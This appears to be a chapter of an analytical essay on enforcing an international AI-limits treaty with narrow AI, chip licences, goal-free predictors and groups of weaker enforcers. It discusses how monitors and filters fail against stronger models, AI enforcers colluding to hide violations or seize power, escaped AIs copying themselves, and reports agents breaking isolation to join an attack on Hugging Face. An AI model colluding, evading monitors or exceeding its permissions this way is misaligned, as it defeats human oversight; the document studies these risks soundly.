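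Specialised systems do best when the rules stay fixed and success is easy to measure, as in chess or in comparing two sets of customs records. They have less of an advantage when useful ideas can come from anywhere. That is likely to be the case in fighting a capable AI, because the AI will look for whatever the enforcer's designers didn't consider.

### A world police built from narrow AI

The most ambitious plan for a narrow enforcer adapts Goertzel's AI Nanny, which was to be more intelligent than people. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe and that countries probably won't cooperate to prevent one, so he considers a global "AI Police" that would get its power from surveillance and data analysis rather than from general intelligence. He bases the idea on software such as Palantir, which finds hidden connections in large databases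 and which New Orleans used to identify people who might commit crimes. The AI Police would have monitoring tools in every research centre able to build dangerous AI, and would look for early signs of forbidden work.

The police would need authority over the whole world, and Turchin thinks they would most probably get it by conquest or the threat of it. An intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, such as the US National Security Agency or its Chinese equivalent, would secretly develop narrow AIs that together gave it a decisive strategic advantage. These AIs might locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, break its codes or plan a first strike that left it unable to retaliate. The superpower would then take control, set up the police, and ban or slow advanced AI research. Turchin expects the advantage to last no more than a year, so the superpower would have to decide quickly whether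 to use it.

Turchin says he isn't recommending this plan, which he calls "dangerous but realistic". If the superpower overestimated its lead, the attempt could start a world war. If it succeeded, the result could be a totalitarian world government, perhaps a corrupt one run for private profit. That government might fail to foresee new dangers without advanced AI, but developing it would bring back the original problem of how to control it. Turchin also worries that the police would miss dangers at their own centre.

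These dangers come from what the system lets its owners do. They do not require the AI to be intelligent or to want anything, so narrow knowledge does not prevent them. A limits agreement would make conquest unnecessary because states would admit the monitoring tools voluntarily, but somebody would still run a worldwide surveillance system.

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) describe several levels of intelligence for a Nanny, from a surveillance network with very little intelligence to Goertzel's version. They hope for a "Goldilocks' path", with a system strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control. They also warn that a country building an AI to stop everyone else's might provoke a nuclear attack before finishing it.

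### Too weak to be dangerous, too weak to help

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that no AI can be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be an enforcer. *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) calls an action that stops everyone else from building a catastrophic AI a "pivotal act". His example, which he doesn't recommend, is burning every GPU in the world. An AI that could do that could also do terrible things. An AI too weak to be dangerous, which he compares to a sponge, wouldn't prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Nobody has found a pivotal act that a safely weak AI could perform, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody will, because if the task were that easy, people could already do it themselves.

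Critics correctly point out that failing to find such an act doesn't prove that none exists, but states still have nothing to build. Another reply is that an AI might be superhuman at one useful task, such as designing a particular machine, and ordinary at everything else. Yudkowsky answers that skills learned for one task carry over to others. Nobody can build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones, because what it learns about driving red cars also applies to blue ones.

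A better reply is that Yudkowsky's argument assumes an AI developer acting against rivals who refuse to stop. Under a limits agreement, most of those rivals have consented to stop, and governments supply the access and force that the AI lacks. A modest program that detects missing chips can then contribute to a very powerful act. Yudkowsky accepts that a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software would remove the deadline. In 2023 he publicly called for an international ban that governments would enforce, if necessary, with air strikes on data centres, which don't require a superintelligence.

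Yudkowsky is still right that nothing harmless can do the job, because a coalition that can close every data centre in the world is dangerous even if its software is not. But people have long experience of restraining armies and governments, and none of restraining a superintelligence. His objection is much harder to answer if the leading states haven't agreed to stop, or if a violator has already finished its system.

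### Rules built into chips

A chip that won't do forbidden work would be narrow in almost every way. Its main components are already familiar from phones and bank cards. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip so that the chip can prove its identity. It also stores the public key of the treaty's inspectors. When the chip starts, it runs only software with a valid digital signature. It also needs a licence, a signed message that names the chip and states how many operations it may perform. The chip counts its operations and stops at that limit. To prevent an owner from reusing an old licence, the chip puts a new random number in each licence request and accepts only a licence that contains that number.

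Greater intelligence helps an owner very little in forging a signature by brute force, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts with typical modern methods. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take about ten trillion years. An intelligent violator would instead look for a flaw in the chip or the signature method, or try to steal the inspectors' key.

A chip can also provide a rough check on its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore could not pass this test from Beijing.

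What the chip can't check is the purpose of its work. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips gives each of them only a thousandth of the calculation, and nothing in that share need reveal the size of the whole. One solution is to let each chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of others. At the speeds used earlier, a group of 80 H100s working for a year would perform

80 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁴ operations.

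Smaller groups couldn't reach the MIRI draft's limit within a year, but they could still run many existing models for users. Training methods that tolerate slow connections would weaken this rule by letting several groups work together, and better algorithms would weaken it too. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years about nine chips could do what 80 do now, and a single server typically holds eight.

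The closest thing to a real test of a narrow enforcer went badly. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that detected when they were being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran those calculations at about half speed. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the restriction from one model, and by May 2022 outside programmers had bypassed it on most of the others. Nvidia only wanted to make the cards less attractive to miners, so a chip designed to enforce a treaty could have much stronger protection. But it would also have to resist a state's engineers, who could take thousands of chips apart.

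A rule built into a chip has no effect on chips that lack it. The world already has about 20 million leading AI chips. If their owners scrapped or modified 99 per cent of them, about 200,000 would remain without the rule, several times as many as the defecting state needs. A state with its own chip factory could also leave the rule out. Turchin and colleagues saw the same difficulty with closing chip factories, because existing computers may be enough to build advanced AI. Old chips break down and fall behind newer ones, so the problem should shrink over time if new chips carry the rule.

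### A predictor without goals

Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is narrow in a different way. It would know as much as possible about the world but have no goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace much of the danger of current AI to how developers train it. Models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then learn to produce answers that people reward. Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true.

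Its developers would first sort the training data. They would record most text as something somebody said, and only material such as direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs as fact. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the system would have to explain why they say so, and the best explanation is that they are mistaken.

The central component, the Predictor, then learns to approximate

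Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ represents its beliefs before seeing any data, Dₙ is the sorted data, x is the context and y is the statement in question. Suppose that 2 per cent of companies hide chips, and one of them tells inspectors that it hides none. Honest and dishonest companies would both say this, so the probability that it is hiding chips should stay at 2 per cent. A model that had learned to repeat what companies say would get this wrong.

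Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, compared it to a weather model, which has no preference about whether it rains. A separate program uses the predictions to block any action that would raise the odds of harm too far above those of doing nothing. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor first estimates the likely benefits and harms, and other safeguards check the result independently.

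An enforcer might consider cutting the power to a suspected data centre. Suppose this carries a 3 per cent chance of serious harm, compared with 1 per cent if the enforcer does nothing. The odds of harm roughly triple, so a program that allowed them only to double would block the action. But if a forbidden model may be nearly ready, doing nothing might carry a 10 per cent chance of harm, and the same program would allow the power cut. The decision therefore depends on whether the program's designers counted harm caused by the violator as well as harm caused by the enforcer.

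Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a catastrophe, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If 20 errors were needed and each independently had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But if a single hidden cause could produce every error, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. The assumptions are meant to exclude such a cause, and the main uncertainty is whether a real training process would satisfy them. Nobody has yet built the full system, and the paper specifies what the data-sorting step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

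The proof also assumes that nobody has selected the data to mislead the Predictor. This is a serious limitation for an enforcer, because much of its evidence comes from the companies and states it polices. A false statement would enter the data as a claim, but a reading from a tampered power meter could enter as fact. The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who use an honest Predictor for harmful purposes.

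Another objection is that a weak Predictor couldn't supervise a strong AI. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a filter with less computing power than the model it protects can't reliably block every harmful prompt. Roughly, an attacker can hide a request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. A further question in the paper is why anyone would use the untrusted model at all if the filter has to be as capable.

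In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that the same Predictor could both propose actions and judge them, if people asked it different questions. There would then be no stronger, untrusted model to supervise, although a flaw in the Predictor would affect both the proposals and the judgements.

Scientist AI is therefore an answer to premise 4 rather than premise 2. The Predictor may need to be about as capable as a violator's AI to foresee what that AI will do, and its knowledge would certainly not be narrow. Bengio claims that it could be that capable without being dangerous in itself. His organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but building a Predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. A limits agreement would help by slowing the development of the models that the Predictor has to catch up with.

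### Whether an enforcer would stay narrow

An AI that is narrow when it starts work may not remain so, and narrow knowledge is hard to achieve even at the start. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of a model it released in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but its predecessor had scored only 33, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the rest probably came from general programming skill, as Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars would suggest.

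Removing facts seems to work better than removing skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it, and the filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use the dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. States could therefore probably build a chip-tracing AI with little knowledge of viruses, but not one that could write good software and was bad at hacking.

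A lack of goals may be even easier to undo. Bengio told Wiblin that the Predictor could become an agent if people asked it which actions were most likely to achieve a goal safely. He believes such an agent could keep the same guarantees, but those guarantees don't cover people who give it harmful goals or remove its safeguards. Turchin and colleagues cite the argument that AI tools tend to turn into agents because agents are more efficient. An enforcer's operators would feel pressure to make it an agent whenever an alert arrived at night and the system had to wait for a person to approve its advice.

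Limits on permissions and reach also depend on the operators, but these limits are the easiest for outsiders to check. Inspectors can more easily see whether a computer has a network cable than whether a model has a hidden goal. But each successful violation would give states a reason to connect the enforcer to another database or let it act without approval. A series of such changes could produce a general enforcer without anyone deciding to build one.

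### What narrow enforcers could do

Narrow systems suit some of the four tasks much better than others:

| Task | Narrow systems that could help | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden activity | Programs that compare chip sales, power use and satellite images | The right to enter suspect buildings |
| Checking declared activity | Power meters, chip licences and proof checkers | A reliable judgement of what a model would do |
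| Stopping a violation | Chips that stop without a licence | Force, where chips have no such rule |
| Surviving attack | Small, isolated devices | The skill to defend the larger networks that connect them |

A narrow enforcer is better able to survive attack. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives computer security as one reason to prefer specialised systems. If programmers leave one serious flaw in every 1,000 lines of code, a meter with 10,000 lines has ten flaws, and a system with ten million lines has 10,000. People can find and fix ten flaws, and might even prove that none are left.

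Narrow tools are probably enough against the hidden laboratory, because the enforcer mainly needs better records of existing chips. A coalition with 500,000 H100-equivalents would also have 500 times the laboratory's computing power, far more than LeCun's argument requires.

Chip licences would help most against a state that expels inspectors and starts a forbidden run in a permitted data centre. In the earlier example, that run took 58 days, and the other states needed 61 days to notice and respond. If each licence lasted a week, the run would stop about 12 per cent of the way to 10²⁶ FLOP unless the state's engineers could remove the lock. If they started work on the day the inspectors left and took L days, where L is more than seven, the run would finish after

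58 + (L − 7) days.

The other states would be in time if L were more than ten, so the lock could be breakable as long as it held for about a week and a half. But a careful state would practise breaking the lock on a few spare chips before it expelled anyone, as the Go program practised on KataGo. Licences also wouldn't restrict 50,000 chips that the state had never registered. The enforcer would still rely on narrow search tools and the access that other states could obtain for it to find those chips.

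A forbidden AI that has already been built is the hardest case for a narrow enforcer. If it ran only on licensed chips, inspectors could stop it within a week by refusing to renew the licences, however intelligent it was. But it would have that week to copy itself to machines that don't need licences. A narrow AI built to hunt the copies would have no version of the forbidden AI to practise on and no fixed rules to rely on, and the copies could change their methods as soon as it learned them. The enforcer would probably need broad skills, including the hacking ability that Moonshot couldn't remove.

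## Many weaker enforcers in place of one strong one

An enforcer can have broad skills that are spread across many systems. A police force can catch a burglar who is faster and cleverer than any of its officers, because it has thousands of them and they share what they know. If a group of weaker AIs could outmatch a violator in the same way, step 3 of the argument would fail, since no single system would have to be the most capable in the world.

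A defender of the argument could reply that the group is the most capable system. This is fair if its members always act together. But if each member can refuse to take part, the group is easier to stop than a singleton, because it loses strength whenever members withdraw.

### Where numbers add up

A group of weaker enforcers can do work that none of them could do alone if the work can be divided, as a search for hidden chips can. If ten agencies divide the 30,000 data centres that could house the hidden laboratory, each has only 3,000 to check. Adding enforcers helps less when success depends on the ability of the best one, as it does in seeing through a very clever deception. If a violator has forged its power records so well that only a brilliant analyst would notice, ten average analysts may all approve them.

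Suppose that ten checkers each have a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If they all miss the same things, the chance is still 20 per cent, and nine of the checkers add nothing.

Most real groups would fall between these extremes. If half of all violations use a disguise that fools every checker, and each checker catches 40 per cent of the rest, then each catches 20 per cent overall. Ten together catch about 50 per cent, and a thousand would do no better. A violator who knew about the disguise would use it every time, and the group would then catch nothing.

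Larger groups also raise more false alarms. The table assumes that the ten checkers are independent and that each wrongly accuses 5 per cent of innocent sites.

| Checkers who must agree | Violations caught | Innocent sites accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 2 of 10 | 62% | 9% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6% | Almost none |

A majority vote would make this group of weak checkers far worse than any one of its members. They work best when a single discovery is enough, which requires an easy way to confirm it. A hidden chip is easy to confirm because whoever finds it can show it to everyone else, but a checker who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities may have no evidence to show.

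Experiments with AI agents also show that whether a group does better than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group, using the same computing budget for each. Groups did up to 81 per cent better at financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts. Every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse at a planning game in which each step depended on the last. An enforcer might therefore use a group to read company accounts and a single system to plan its response.

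Some of the advantage of groups may come from making more attempts. *PACE* (2026), a review of such experiments, covers 360 comparisons in which the single model could also try several times. Groups scored about five percentage points lower on average, and scored higher in only 24 per cent of the comparisons. This matters little for safety, because repeated attempts do not make the model itself more capable.

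### How independent AI checkers are

Current AI models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the main test φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent.

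Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was correct on only 84.3 per cent. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though with four options and 15 models, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. An enforcer could use these correct answers only if it could tell which model was right.

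People's errors seem to be more independent than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Upgrading every checker could therefore make each one better but the group less diverse. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are also more alike among models from the same developer, which would be a problem if a limits agreement left only a few developers.

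Weaker models can still sometimes match or beat a stronger one when combined. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of AI forecasters, using past results to set each one's weight. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. There were about 70 pairs per group on average, so an enforcer would need a way to choose a good pair in advance. Adding more models did not consistently help. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) also reports results in which a weaker model combined with a stronger one scored below the stronger one alone.

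Checkers may be more independent if they examine different evidence than if they run on different models. One could read power meters, another could compare bank records, and a third could interview staff. A violator would then have to deceive each one in a different way, even if all three were copies of the same AI.

### Dividing the enforcer's powers

States could also divide the work so that no system can do harm alone. One AI would search for violations but could only send reports. A second would judge the evidence but have no connection to the outside world. A third could cut off a data centre, but only on a signed order from the second.

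If each of the three systems had an independent 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, all three would be misaligned in about one case in 8,000. If they were copies of one model, that chance could be as high as 5 per cent. But dividing the work makes the whole somewhat less reliable. If each system does its own job correctly 95 per cent of the time, all three do so only 86 per cent of the time.

One bad system might still cause harm by deceiving the others. A misaligned searcher could forge evidence against a hospital, and an honest judge and an honest third system might then cut off the hospital's computers. To prevent this, the judge would have to be good enough to spot the forgery. Dividing the work therefore limits what each system can do, but it doesn't make the hardest job easier.

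The engineer Eric Drexler proposes a similar division in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Competing AI systems would suggest plans and criticise each other's, and people would choose among the plans with AI advice. Specialised agents would then carry out small parts of the chosen plan while other systems monitored the results. Drexler thinks this could work even with superintelligent components. The arrangement would then be a way to control very capable systems, which an enforcer would still have to build.

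### Many hands on the off-switch

A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence, which builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would have many states share the power to stop dangerous AI. A joint body would gather most of the world's advanced computing into a few monitored sites and develop the leading AI there. It would punish violators in steps, withdrawing first its best models, then all its advanced models, and finally ordinary computing. States would separately hold remote off-switches, which a minority of perhaps 30 per cent could trigger together. The sites would be far from cities so that a state could bomb them as a last resort.

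The low threshold makes it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project. Suppose each of 20 members has an independent 40 per cent chance of voting to stop one. The chance that at least six do so is 87 per cent, but the chance that a majority of 11 do is only 13 per cent. If each member also had a 10 per cent chance of voting to stop a harmless project, at least six would vote to stop it about 1 per cent of the time.

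However, this design still relies on the superior enforcer that step 3 describes, because the joint body would have more computing power and better AI than anyone else. The member states would be meant to restrain it with off-switches, but these would be unreliable against a much more capable AI and wouldn't work on the defecting state's 50,000 secret chips.

### Agents that police themselves

Treaty-following agents also avoid the need for a stronger enforcer. Each agent checks its own conduct, so its skill at enforcement could grow along with its other skills.

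*Treaty-Following AI* describes how this might work. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would write down which parts of the treaty might apply and the plausible ways to read them. If the text was unclear, it would consult other international law or rulings by a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed. To save computation, it might do the full analysis only in doubtful cases and reuse the reasoning of agents that had faced similar ones.

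AI is getting better at legal work, but an AI that is skilled in law will not necessarily obey it. In a 2025 student competition in international law, judges gave anonymous AI-written arguments average to superior scores but found their substantive analysis weak. In another experiment, models correctly described how lawyers establish a rule of customary law but had not used that method to reach their own answers. An agent could likewise write a perfect legal analysis and act for other reasons.

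Using many such agents adds less protection than it might seem. If a secret project used 1,000 agents and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, at least one would almost certainly refuse. But the design only requires agents to refuse forbidden work, not to report it, so the owner could give that agent's work to another. If the agents were copies of one model, a trick that got past one agent's rules would probably work on all of them.

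The hidden laboratory and the defecting state could also use agents that were never trained to follow the treaty. The forbidden system itself, once finished, would follow the treaty only if its makers had trained it to, and they would have little reason to do so after breaking the treaty to build it. Treaty-following agents would therefore help most with states that intend to comply but worry about what their own AI might do, or about officials who might misuse it.

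### AI teams that leave safety to someone else

Adding guards can make a place less secure. In *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could happen at American nuclear sites. The guards might share a weakness, each might leave the work to the others, and managers who felt well protected might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of these three effects.

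AI teams can fail in a similar way. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times.

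The teams' software caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. But greater capability did not always widen the gap. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

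Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the results less well in the news task. Similarly, in an enforcement group, one agency might notice missing chips and another unusual power use, while each assumed that someone else was handling the case.

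Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. The safety lead used the same model as its colleagues, so it was no more capable, but it had a clear duty and permission to change anyone's work.

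### AI teams that fail to coordinate

Enforcers from different states would also have different masters. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this kind of group in 77 scenarios, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. Claude Opus 5 had these results in three of the four settings:

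| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a deadline | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients seeking places at a full clinic | Patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

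In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Larger teams were sometimes less active. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent when the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen. On average, two or three agents acted in the teams of four, and fewer than two in the teams of sixteen.

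Missing information didn't cause every failure. In the clinic scenarios that spread the facts across several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients in time. In 80 per cent of those cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the teams' overall success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent.

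Simple rules for sharing information also helped. In the meals and trips setting, agents often completed an order before reading their messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agent then honoured the request in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent without the rule. An enforcement group could similarly stop any member from closing a case before reading the others' reports.

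A team lead, even one that could only give advice, usually helped when agents shared the computing budget. This suggests that an enforcement group could have a leader without giving it control of weapons or off-switches. The evidence is mixed, because telling programmers in the sepsis study to report concerns to the manager did not reliably help.

Both studies tested only how well groups coordinated. They show that adding up the members' abilities overestimates what a group can do. Neither included an opponent trying to deceive the group, so they can't show whether many weak AIs would defeat a stronger one.

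### Collusion among enforcers

The members of a group might also collude to hide a violation or seize power. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that designers can prevent this. Collusion is easiest when the systems are few and similar, and can communicate freely and observe one another's choices over time. Designers could use many different systems with conflicting goals, restrict their communication, and arrange the work so that one honest member could expose the rest.

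Suppose that a system gains s if the collusion succeeds, r if it informs on the others, and nothing if somebody else informs first. If the chance that all the others stay silent is q, it joins them when

q × s > r.

If nine others each stay silent 90 per cent of the time, q is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. A reward worth 40 per cent of s would be enough to make a system inform. Identical copies could expect one another to make the same choice, so q would be close to 1 and the reward would have to be worth at least as much as s. People would also need to know what the systems wanted in order to offer them a reward.

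The main objection is that systems much more capable than people might cooperate in ways nobody had foreseen. They might predict one another's decisions well enough to collude without exchanging messages. Conflicting goals may not prevent this, because sharing power could serve each system's goals better than being switched off. Drexler's supporters reply that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee cooperation, and that his conditions give each system reasons not to collude. Neither side has proved its case, but Drexler's is more convincing for systems near human level than for systems far beyond it.

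Restricting communication between agents has already failed at least once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The case shows that designers can't assume a barrier between agents will hold, although these agents were pursuing a shared task and so were not the kind of group Drexler recommends.

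Collusion is harder when some members are too simple to take part. A proof checker or a power meter can't bargain with anyone, although somebody could still tamper with it.

### The time it takes to agree

Requiring many members to agree protects against a few bad ones, but it takes longer. Suppose ten members each take five days on average to approve an action, and their times are independent and follow an exponential distribution. The table shows the average wait for enough approvals, and how much an escaped AI would spread in that time if its copies doubled every day.

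| Approvals needed | Average wait | Growth in copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half a day | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 1.7 days | 3 times |
| 6 | 4.2 days | 19 times |
| 10 | 14.6 days | 26,000 times |

The members may have time to reach even a unanimous decision when the violation is a forbidden training run. In the earlier example of a state that expelled inspectors, a response that other states had agreed in advance left 43 days to spare. But if a finished system is spreading, waiting for all ten members to agree would probably be disastrous.

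The group could let any member act at once and review the decision afterwards, as MIRI's draft does. But if each of the ten had a 2 per cent chance a year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 18 per cent a year.
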